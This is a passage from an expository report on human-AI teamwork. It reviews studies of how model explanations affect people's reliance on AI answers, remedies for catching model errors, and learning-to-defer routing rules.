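If most people were right where the model was wrong, h was large, and if the model was seldom right where people were wrong, m was small. Since the difference between h and m is the difference in accuracy, both accounts can hold only if people were clearly more accurate than the model on these 50 reviews. They may have been, because the 85% comes from a pilot that preceded the final selection. But in that case people and model were not equally accurate on this task, and people had good reason to ignore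 the model.

### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong questions?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed the LSAT data and found that, even if explanations make people over-rely on a model, getting them to follow it less would achieve little. Participants in every condition followed the model more often than the ideal chooser would have. But a chooser who had to follow it just as often, and could pick the best questions for doing so, would have scored nearly as well as the ideal one. Almost all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the model's answer on the wrong questions.

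Suppose a participant and the model disagree on ten questions. The model is right on five, the participant is right on four, and both are wrong on the last. To get the best score, she needs to follow the model only on the five questions it got right. If she also follows it on the question both got wrong, she loses nothing. But suppose she follows it on three of the questions it got right, two that she got right herself, and the one both got wrong. She has still followed it six times, but she misses four right answers. Telling her to follow the model five times instead of six would barely reduce that loss.

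The explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. The teams did better than either the person or the model alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. Information that adjusts people's general level of trust, such as a reminder that the model gets only 65% of these questions right, would address the smaller loss. To reduce the larger one, designers need explanations that differ noticeably between questions where the model is likely to be right and questions where it isn't.

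The main calculation uses the upper bound for the ideal chooser, which gives that chooser more knowledge than any participant could have. Discrimination loss was still the main loss when the researchers grouped similar cases instead. The reanalysis is also limited because it has to draw participants' unaided answers from the distribution of human answers to each question.

### Language models as assistants

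The review model could only highlight words. A language model can also give reasons, propose alternatives or divide up a task, which might make its errors easier to find. Shi and colleagues tested such help on 3,957 items from eight sets of tasks relevant to AI safety, such as judging whether a model was lying or whether a plan for a robot was dangerous. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters in an online pool and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

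People working alone were right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. The two were close partly by design, because the researchers left out sets of tasks on which a test model scored 70% or more. Only the person was right on 12.7% of items (h), and only the model was right on 15.5% (m), so each could still have corrected many of the other's errors.

The raters had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, so that raters would not defer to the model's top-ranked answer. In the second, Google's Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The rater could edit these suggestions and reviewed the final answer.

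| | Several answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| People alone, where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| People with help, where the model was wrong | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change with help, where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help were right much less often where the model was wrong. The figures imply that the share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% without help to about 7.1% with it. Oracle accuracy, the score from always picking the right answer when either the person or Sonnet has it, therefore fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%. With Gemini's subtasks, people scored about a point higher than Gemini alone, which could be chance.

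Listing several candidate answers did not keep raters from choosing the model's top one when it was wrong. On the lie-detection items, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one. On questions about which reply people preferred in a conversation, 16% did. Picking at random from three candidates would give the right answer a third of the time. Raters couldn't see the ranking, so the model's wrong answers may have seemed plausible to them too, or its reason for the wrong answer may have been more convincing. The subtasks often left raters little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

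Help sometimes made raters worse at recognising unsafe plans, which matters more for safety than recognising safe ones. In one set, raters without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for raters given several answers and 84.9% for raters given subtasks. Both groups with help were, however, more accurate on the safe plans.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show whether they assigned participants at random, so some of the differences could come from who took part in each study. For instance, all the unassisted answers about the robot plans came from just 11 people. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

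Data handling could also have distorted the comparison. On the cultural questions, the researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ratings because of their format, but almost none of the ratings made with subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent benefit before the researchers corrected the problem.

Two further limits affect what these results show about explanations. First, "where the model was wrong" refers to the answer the model gave on its own, which could differ from what it showed a rater. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when working alone but the assistant could not, and showing several answers lowered people's accuracy on one set of these questions by 26.3 points. Second, and more importantly, no group saw only the model's answer, so people with help may have repeated its errors because of its reasons or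 simply because they had seen its answers.

### Visual puzzles and law questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the model's answer. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written argument from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model's answer.

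The explanation made people more confident in their answers but not more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

In a second study, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, attempted ten such puzzles. Those working alone got 24.6% right. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the model got 60% right, so this is another case where the model was much more accurate than the people. The groups that saw the model's answers got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and nothing added to the bare answer made a significant difference.

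The third study used LSAT questions, again with a model that answered 60% correctly. Each of 80 participants answered ten questions with one of four kinds of support.

| LSAT support | Model's right answers accepted | Model's errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
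| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the bare answer. Persuasion alone could explain the roughly 16 points that came from accepting more of the model's right answers, but not the other 8, which came from correcting more of its errors. This group was also the only one to beat the model.

The two tasks may differ in how easily a person can check the explanation. An LSAT question is only a few sentences long, so a reader can check each step of a written argument against the text. A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check against the picture. The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and in both studies they helped much less than ChatGPT-5's explanations did here. One possible reason is that the expert's arguments for wrong answers were unusually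 hard to fault.

It is unclear whether this result applies to equal partners, because no group answered the LSAT questions alone. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%, well below the model's 60%, so unaided people were probably weaker than the model. Each group also had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers. Out of 80 chances to correct the model, people took 38 when they saw the language model's explanation and 22 when they saw only the answer. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction. Two different measures would rarely match exactly, so one figure may be a copying mistake, which makes the evidence that explanations improved error correction less secure.

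In an earlier abstract of this work, Cohen, Feng and Bloch described a "Persuasion Paradox" in which fluent explanations increase people's confidence and reliance without reliably making them more accurate. They wrote that explanations of the visual puzzles substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the model's errors. In the later paper, people corrected 16.2% of errors with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities, but the differences between the kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

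### More persuasive wording

If explanations work mainly by persuading, more persuasive ones should increase reliance more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a pupil would pass a class. They saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either on its own or with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

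The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the mildly persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. The extreme version did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. It also slowed their decisions, even though timing began only after the full explanation had appeared.

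In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. Without explanations, people followed the right predictions more often than the wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which fits the results for beer reviews.

The study had no group of people working without the model, so it can't show how their accuracy compared with the model's. GPT-4o was right on about 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. In an earlier experiment on income that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, people alone were right 65% of the time, so the model probably had an advantage on the income task.

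Accuracy stayed the same, although extra reliance on a stronger model should raise it a little. If people agreed with a 70%-accurate model 5 percentage points more often at random, their expected accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

### Trained people and longer tasks

Of these studies, only the one by Bansal and colleagues both paired people with an equally accurate model and tested what explanations added. Shi and colleagues also studied equally accurate pairs, but had no group that saw only the model's answer. The other two studies tested explanations, but either did not match accuracy or did not measure how people performed alone. Bansal and colleagues' 2021 result plausibly carries over to language models, because studies have repeatedly found that people shown explanations accept more wrong answers. But the LSAT result from Cohen and colleagues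 is a reason not to treat it as a rule, especially for tasks where a reader can check an argument against a short text.

Most of the participants were also online workers without special training in the task. A specialist might notice a flaw in an explanation that a crowd worker would accept. There is some evidence that medical training alone does not remove the problem. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, but lowered it where the AI was wrong. Students still lack the experience of doctors who may have seen a hundred patients with the same symptoms.

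The pattern also seems to extend beyond artificial tasks. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study in which evaluators screened real entries to a competition for social-purpose projects. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made the evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve the outcome.

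The length of the task could matter as much as the person's expertise. Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on a review and about a minute on an LSAT question. They could often judge a review themselves faster than they could examine the model's reasons. A lawyer who can't read all of a 200-page contract might gain a great deal from an explanation that points to the decisive clause, because she could then check it. But the same explanation might also lead her to overlook a problem elsewhere. We can't tell from experiments with short texts which effect would be larger.

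These experiments also judged explanations mainly by accuracy. Some participants used highlights to read faster, and a firm might value the time saved even if errors didn't fall.

Finally, participants in the experiments by Bansal and Marusich learned after every item whether they had been right, so they could notice when the model tended to fail. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether an applicant repays, so she has far fewer chances to discover that a convincing explanation was wrong. But someone who works with the same model for years may eventually learn its weaknesses, which people have little time to do in a session of 20 or 50 items.

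## What helps people catch a model's mistakes?

When a person and a model are equally accurate, an intervention makes the team more accurate only if it raises RSR (how often the person keeps their own right answer) by more than it lowers RAIR (how often the person adopts the model's right answer). Making people warier of every answer doesn't do this. Researchers have tried making answers easier to check, hiding the model's verdict, slowing people down, presenting opposing arguments, and correcting people's views of their own skill.

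### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check whether the answer is correct. Suppose a program gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the encyclopaedia sentence that states this. A reader who trusts the encyclopaedia can accept the answer after reading that sentence. If a program instead labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

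Checking a model's solution saves the most effort when the solution is hard to find but easy to recognise. Fok and Weld compare such tasks to NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether three colours are enough to colour every point of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take a computer an enormous number of steps, but anyone can check a finished one by looking once at each link. This check doesn't depend on how the model found the colouring, so an explanation can help people check an answer even if it misdescribes the model's reasoning.

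The possible gain from explanations is large. In the earlier example, the person and the model are each 80% accurate and make independent errors. With a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6, they reach 84.8% together. If explanations let the person tell for certain who is right in half of their disagreements, and she handles the other half as before, her RAIR rises to 0.85, her RSR rises to 0.8, and the team reaches 90.4%.

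To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and the team beat both the person and the model. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the team didn't beat both. In the other three, which include the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, teams beat both with or without explanations. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the studies had reported their results, which makes the perfect match between verification and team success weaker evidence for their theory.

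Verification also has limits. If a program's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but there may still be another way out. The person then has to solve the maze from scratch, and she may reject a correct answer because the explanation for it was wrong. On other tasks, no explanation can show whether the answer is right. A judge can't verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

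The person also needs to know enough to recognise a right answer. Psychologists who study groups describe the same requirement. Someone who has solved a maths puzzle can persuade the rest of her group if they can follow the proof and she has the ability, motivation and time to show it to them.

### Is checking worth the effort?

Even an easy check takes some effort, and people may skip it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice. A person can solve a problem herself, check the model's answer, or accept it unchecked, and she weighs the effort of each against what a right answer is worth to her. On this account, explanations in earlier experiments failed to reduce over-reliance because they saved too little work. For instance, reading an argument about a law-school admission question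 takes about as much effort as answering the question.

Five studies tested this idea with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit. It was right on 80% of the mazes, about as often as people in pilot studies who worked without help (83.5%). In some groups the AI also showed its route. When its suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall.

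In the first study, the mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, however, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size.

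The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line showing the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can colour the line this way must already have detected that the route is invalid, so it could reject the route without a person's help.

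In another study, 114 people received a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI at the higher rate, perhaps because checking was worth more. If the AI is wrong on 20% of mazes and a check always leads to the right exit, checking is worth an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. If the AI were wrong on only 2% of mazes, checking would be worth just 1 cent at the higher rate. The theory therefore predicts that people will check less as models improve, and will miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

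Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The second amount changed after each choice until the participant found the two options about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They seem to have valued explanations mainly for saving them work.

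These studies predate the wide use of chatbots. The wrong routes contained a flaw that anyone could see, but a language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain no such flaw. The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues provides some evidence, though from small groups, that the approach can work with recent models.

### Evidence without the verdict

Reviewers who see a model's verdict can adopt it without thinking further, but those who see only the material it gathered have to reach their own. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where their fact-checking model was right only 60.5% of the time.

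One group of reviewers worked without the model, and nine other groups each saw a different selection of its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The groups averaged about 72 people. Software had checked that the quotations matched the source word for word.

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall |
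|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The "about 45%" was calculated from the other figures in its row. Reviewers who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did best when the model was right, but much worse than unassisted reviewers when it was wrong. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better than unassisted reviewers when the model was right and no worse when it was wrong. This was the only selection that significantly improved overall accuracy.

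Jain and colleagues suggest that a model's evidence may still be useful when its verdict is wrong. For example, a model might find the right page about a medicine but misread the dose, and a reviewer who sees the quotation can read it correctly. The model's selection of quotations also seems to have mattered, because reviewers who saw only the search results were 68.7% accurate, hardly better than working alone.

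The evidence that quotations help is promising but not strong. The improvement had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons against the same control group, so it could be luck. Quotations did clearly better than showing only the verdict and confidence score, but not significantly better than most of the other selections.

Seeing the quotations no longer made a significant difference in a later round, when reviewers from the same pool had more experience. Unassisted reviewers were right on 74.1% of these sentences in that round, and seeing the model's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An organisation that tests an assistant on new staff may therefore need to test it again once they have had some practice.

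Money reduced over-reliance with the mazes but not here. Jain and colleagues offered some reviewers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among reviewers working without the model, those offered the bonus were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the model got wrong, compared with 61.4% for the others, so they may have tried harder. But reviewers offered the bonus still over-relied on the model when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. This may be because people know a route is wrong when they follow it into a wall, but may still find a mistaken argument convincing after studying it carefully.

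Hiding the verdict can also make people less accurate when the model is usually right. On sentences where the model was more confident, people were more accurate with some of the fuller displays than with quotations alone. The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training, and the sentences came from chatbot answers from late 2023 and early 2024. Newer models may find better evidence, but they may also write more convincing arguments for wrong verdicts.

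### Making people think first

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on people who were given advice by an AI. Some people had to answer before they saw the advice and could then change their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

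Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two of the designs.

| | Right ingredient removed, all meals | Right ingredient removed, AI wrong |
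|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing functions | 57% | 27% |

For meals the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice at once found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without the AI. Forcing functions raised the 8% to 27%, which closed a little under half of the gap.

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also followed less of the good advice. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw the advice at once, but in only about 67% with a forcing function. If those effects stayed the same, forcing functions would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. They would raise accuracy with an AI that is right 70% of the time, but lower it with one that is right 95% of the time.

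The radiologists in Fogliato's study showed a similar pattern when they answered first. Answering first gives a person a reason to think, but no new information about whether her answer or the model's is right.

Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A hospital can require its doctors to answer before seeing the model's answer, but someone choosing between two apps may well pick the one that doesn't make her wait.

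The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found the opposite pattern for explanations, with highlighted routes making the most difference for people who scored low. They found no such difference in the hardest mazes. People who dislike effort may respond better to an easier check than to a demand for more thought, but the comparison is tentative.

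### Opposing arguments, sources and contradictions

People may rely less on a model's wrong explanation if the model also explains the case for the opposite answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, with 80 online workers who checked factual claims. Workers who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as those who used a search engine, and faster, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. When the model explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false, over-reliance fell, but workers were still no more accurate than with the search engine. Showing them the model's explanation alongside search results was no better than showing search results alone.

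Jain and colleagues included a similar test in their fact-checking study. One group saw two complete outputs from the model, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These reviewers were 64.9% accurate, slightly but not significantly less than people working alone. Seeing both outputs didn't mislead reviewers where the model was wrong or help them where it was right. Reviewers may have ignored the outputs because this display had twice as much text as any other. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, so a model that argues better might help more.

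Offering a choice of answers is a milder version of the same idea. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that showing people a model's top two answers helped mainly because they adopted its right suggestions, not because they overrode its errors. In Shi and colleagues' safety-related tasks, people helped by a model were right less often where it was wrong.

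Sources and contradictions may help people catch a model's mistakes more than an explanation alone, because they can differ between right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

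Neither signal is dependable. CORA's wrong answers sometimes came with sources that physicians took as support. A source helps a reader catch an error if she opens it and finds that it doesn't support the answer, but if she takes the link itself as proof, it makes the wrong answer more persuasive.

Contradictions are hard to use for catching mistakes because a model can repeat the same error every time. A designer could look for them by asking the model the same question several times. Jain and colleagues used disagreements between answers only to calculate a confidence score, but showing a reviewer which claims changed might help her decide where to look.

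### A better idea of one's own skill

To decide whether to follow a model, a person also needs some idea of how often she is right herself. If she overrates her skill, she will tend to reject good advice, which lowers her RAIR, and if she underrates it, she will tend to give up her own correct answers, which lowers her RSR.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment with 249 people on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate how well they do. Participants who overestimated their performance relied too little on the AI. A tutorial showing that the AI could be wrong helped people judge their own performance more accurately, and it improved reliance among those who had overestimated themselves. But it may have made reliance worse among those who had underestimated themselves. Explaining the logic behind the AI's advice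 improved neither how accurately people judged their own skill nor how appropriately they relied on the AI.

A single tutorial for everyone can help one group while hurting another. A designer could first measure each person's skill and tell them how they compare with the model, but they still wouldn't know whether they or the model is right about the next case.

To catch a model's mistake, a person needs information about the case itself, and some of it may come from her own intuition. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to think aloud as they used AI predictions. Participants drew on intuitions about the likely outcome, about which features of the case mattered, and about what the AI was bad at. A loan officer might doubt a prediction because it rests on an applicant's postcode,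 or because she knows the model's training data included no applications from a new kind of business.

Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. When the AI showed which features had influenced its prediction, people relied on it too much and made no better decisions. When it showed similar examples instead, people made better decisions, and the person and AI together outperformed either alone. This may be because people have a specific reason to doubt a prediction when they see that the "similar" examples don't resemble the case they are judging. A list of influential features may look sensible even when the prediction is wrong.

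The studies by He and by Chen are both from 2023, and neither tells us how people judge themselves against today's chatbots.

### A team that beat both its members

In a recent experiment, people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people in a classroom played a computer game in which they managed a product's stock. In each period, each player decided how much to order after seeing the current stock, past demand, earlier orders and deliveries, the date and a description of the product. Every sale earned a profit, and every unsold item cost money to store. Some orders arrived late or not at all.

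Players could get advice from a standard formula for managing stock, or from a language model that was given the formula's advice and could depart from it. Each player tried three ways of working, each with a different set of real sales data. The scores below measure profit on a common scale.

| Who placed the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model | 0.482 |
| Person with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
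| Person with the language model's advice and reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People who used the language model's advice scored about 11% higher than the model alone and about 15% higher than people who had only the formula. Both differences were statistically significant in a preregistered analysis. People with no advice might have scored even lower, but the experiment didn't test this because everyone had some advice.

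People seem to have helped by recognizing when the model was wrong about the situation. Baek and colleagues report that people stepped in, for example, when the model didn't account for an order that had gone missing. If a model's calculations still include a missing delivery, it may order too little, but a person who sees that the delivery is overdue can order more. The stock record lets her check this particular assumption, so she doesn't need to decide whether to trust the model in general.

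The game therefore let players check the language model's advice in a way that many experiments don't. Each period showed how earlier decisions had turned out, and the model's mistakes often showed up in the stock. By contrast, a person who judges a single hotel review doesn't return to it. But players always saw the model's reasons along with its advice, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons helped them spot its mistakes.

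Players could also change an order by any amount instead of choosing between two answers. In 2009, Fildes and colleagues examined how staff at four companies adjusted a program's sales forecasts. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while larger ones tended to improve them. This may be because people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones out of habit.

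Players did not bring the same benefit when the model placed the orders and they could give it general guidance every four periods. The score was slightly lower than that of the model alone. Players therefore seem to have helped through their decisions about individual orders, not through general advice on strategy.

A higher average could arise just because weaker players copied the model and stronger ones ignored it, without any player outscoring both the model and their own unaided play. No player faced the same sales data both with and without the model's advice, so the researchers couldn't observe such gains directly, but they could calculate a minimum. If 70% of players with the advice beat the model's own score, and only 30% of comparable players without it do, then at least 40% of players must beat the model with its advice but fall short of it without. Using this kind of bound, Baek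 and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the sales data, did better with the model than either would have done alone.

### How often remedies have worked

The inventory game is a favourable case, but results elsewhere are mixed. In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found that the remedies researchers tried had a positive effect on appropriate reliance in seven studies, a negative effect in five, and no explicit effect in six.

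This count gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one, and it combines very different remedies. The review's final search was in December 2025, so it doesn't cover the most recent experiments.

The participants in these studies also differ from many of the people who will have to catch a model's mistakes at work. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and only two tested people with experience of the field or of AI. Seven studies used a simulated AI, which lets researchers choose its errors. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will find a real model's errors as easy to spot as participants found the errors in these studies, or as hard.

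## Can a rule choose between the two answers?

An organisation can let a rule, rather than the person, decide when to follow the model. This is called routing, and it involves collecting both answers separately and having the rule choose between them. The person answers without seeing the model's answer, so she can't copy its mistakes. But the rule has to identify the cases where she is more likely to be right than the model.

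### Choosing by confidence

Simple routing rules use confidence. The person and the model each give an answer and a confidence score, and a program calibrates the scores against past cases with known answers. For example, if the model was right in 52 of the 60 past cases where its score was above 90%, the program replaces such scores with 87%. The rule can then choose the answer with the higher calibrated confidence, or it can use the model's answer unless the model's confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold, the person only has to answer the cases that fall below it.

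Suppose again that the loan officer and the model each judge 80 of 100 applicants correctly, and that their errors are independent. This table groups the applicants by the model's confidence before calibration.

| Model's confidence | Applicants | Model right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 60% to 90% | 30 | 23 | 24 |
| Above 90% | 60 | 52 | 48 |

A threshold of 60% sends 10 applicants to the officer. She is right about 8 of them, and the model is right about 75 of the other 90, so the team reaches 83%. But the model made only 5 of its 20 errors on the 10 applicants sent to her. She never sees the other 15, although she could have corrected 12 of them.

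With a threshold of 90%, the bank sends her 30 more applicants and the team gets only one more answer right, for a total of 84%. If the bank also sent her the last 60, she would correct about 6 of the model's 8 confident errors but get about 10 wrong that the model had right. The team would be back at 80%, while a perfect chooser would reach 96%.

### Learning when to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence doesn't account for how well the person judges the cases she receives. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is often wrong about a form that lacks pigment. A threshold would send patients with this form to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

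Madras and colleagues therefore proposed "learning to defer", in which developers train a system to make as few errors as possible after the person has answered the cases it passes on. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the system has a classifier, which gives answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to use the classifier's answer or the person's. When all errors are equally serious, training aims to minimise

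system loss = average of [(1 − r) × model's error + r × person's error]

Here r is 1 if the system defers to the person and 0 if it doesn't, and each error term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the loan example with a threshold of 60%, the model makes 15 errors and the officer makes 2, so the system loss is 0.17, compared with 0.20 for either party alone.

An older method, rejection learning, replaces the person's error with a fixed penalty for every case the model passes on. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods can be equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same on every case. If she is better at some cases than others, the fixed penalty leaves out information the rule needs.

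Mozannar and Sontag show that the best possible rule defers to the person whenever their chance of being right is at least as high as that of the model's best answer. The rule bases both chances only on what the model can see. A radiologist may know the patient's history, which the model lacks, but the rule can still learn that radiologists do well on a certain kind of scan.

The system loss is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as an extra label. A network that chooses between "repay" and "default" would then give probabilities to three options, and the loss for one training case is

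−log(probability of the correct label) − [person was right] × log(probability of "defer")

The bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always rewards the network for finding the correct label itself, but rewards it for deferring only on cases the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this training leads to the best possible rule.

For each past case, training requires the model's input, the correct answer and the person's answer. Such records can be hard to get. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining data on real decisions, so they tested their method on partly artificial data, with simulated decision-makers who were highly accurate, strongly biased or inconsistent.

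A rule fitted to one person's strengths may fail with another. Suppose a colleague replaces the loan officer. He is also right about 80 of 100 applicants, but he is right about only 4 of the 10 that the rule sends him. The team's accuracy drops from 83% to 79%, below the model's own. The rule could also fail with the original officer if she gets tired, gains experience or judges differently once she sees only difficult applications.

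Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, because judgements often follow common patterns that may carry over to someone new. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists later methods for deferring to several experts or to a population of them, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary. An organisation that uses any of these rules still needs fresh answers from its own staff to check whether the rule suits them.

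### Training a model for the team

Developers often train a model to be as accurate as possible and only then decide when to consult a person. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, instead trained models to improve the team's results. In their experiments, as summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), training the model jointly with the policy for consulting a person worked better than fixing the model first, and it shifted the model's errors to better fit the person's strengths and weaknesses. This matters most when the model has too little capacity to learn every part of the task well.

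Mozannar and Sontag use an invented example to show why a model's capacity matters. A model that can only separate two labels with a straight line classifies cases from two groups. An expert classifies the larger group perfectly. If the developers train the model on both groups, its line will probably fit neither. If they train the model and the deferral rule together, the system can leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one.

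A less accurate model may also make a better partner if its errors are easier to predict. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the problem herself. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, and she can choose between two models:

- Model A is right on 80 cases out of 100, but its confidence is no guide to which ones.
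- Model B is right on only 78, but these include 59 of the 60 cases where it is most confident.

With model A, she gets 80% whether she accepts its answers or solves everything herself. With model B, she can accept the 60 confident answers and solve the other 40 herself, which gives 59 + 32 = 91%. On real datasets from high-stakes fields, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that the most accurate model didn't always give the best expected team results, which depended on the person's skill and how serious mistakes were. Hemmer and colleagues similarly sacrificed accuracy when they trained their complementary network.

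### Pointing out what the recommendation missed

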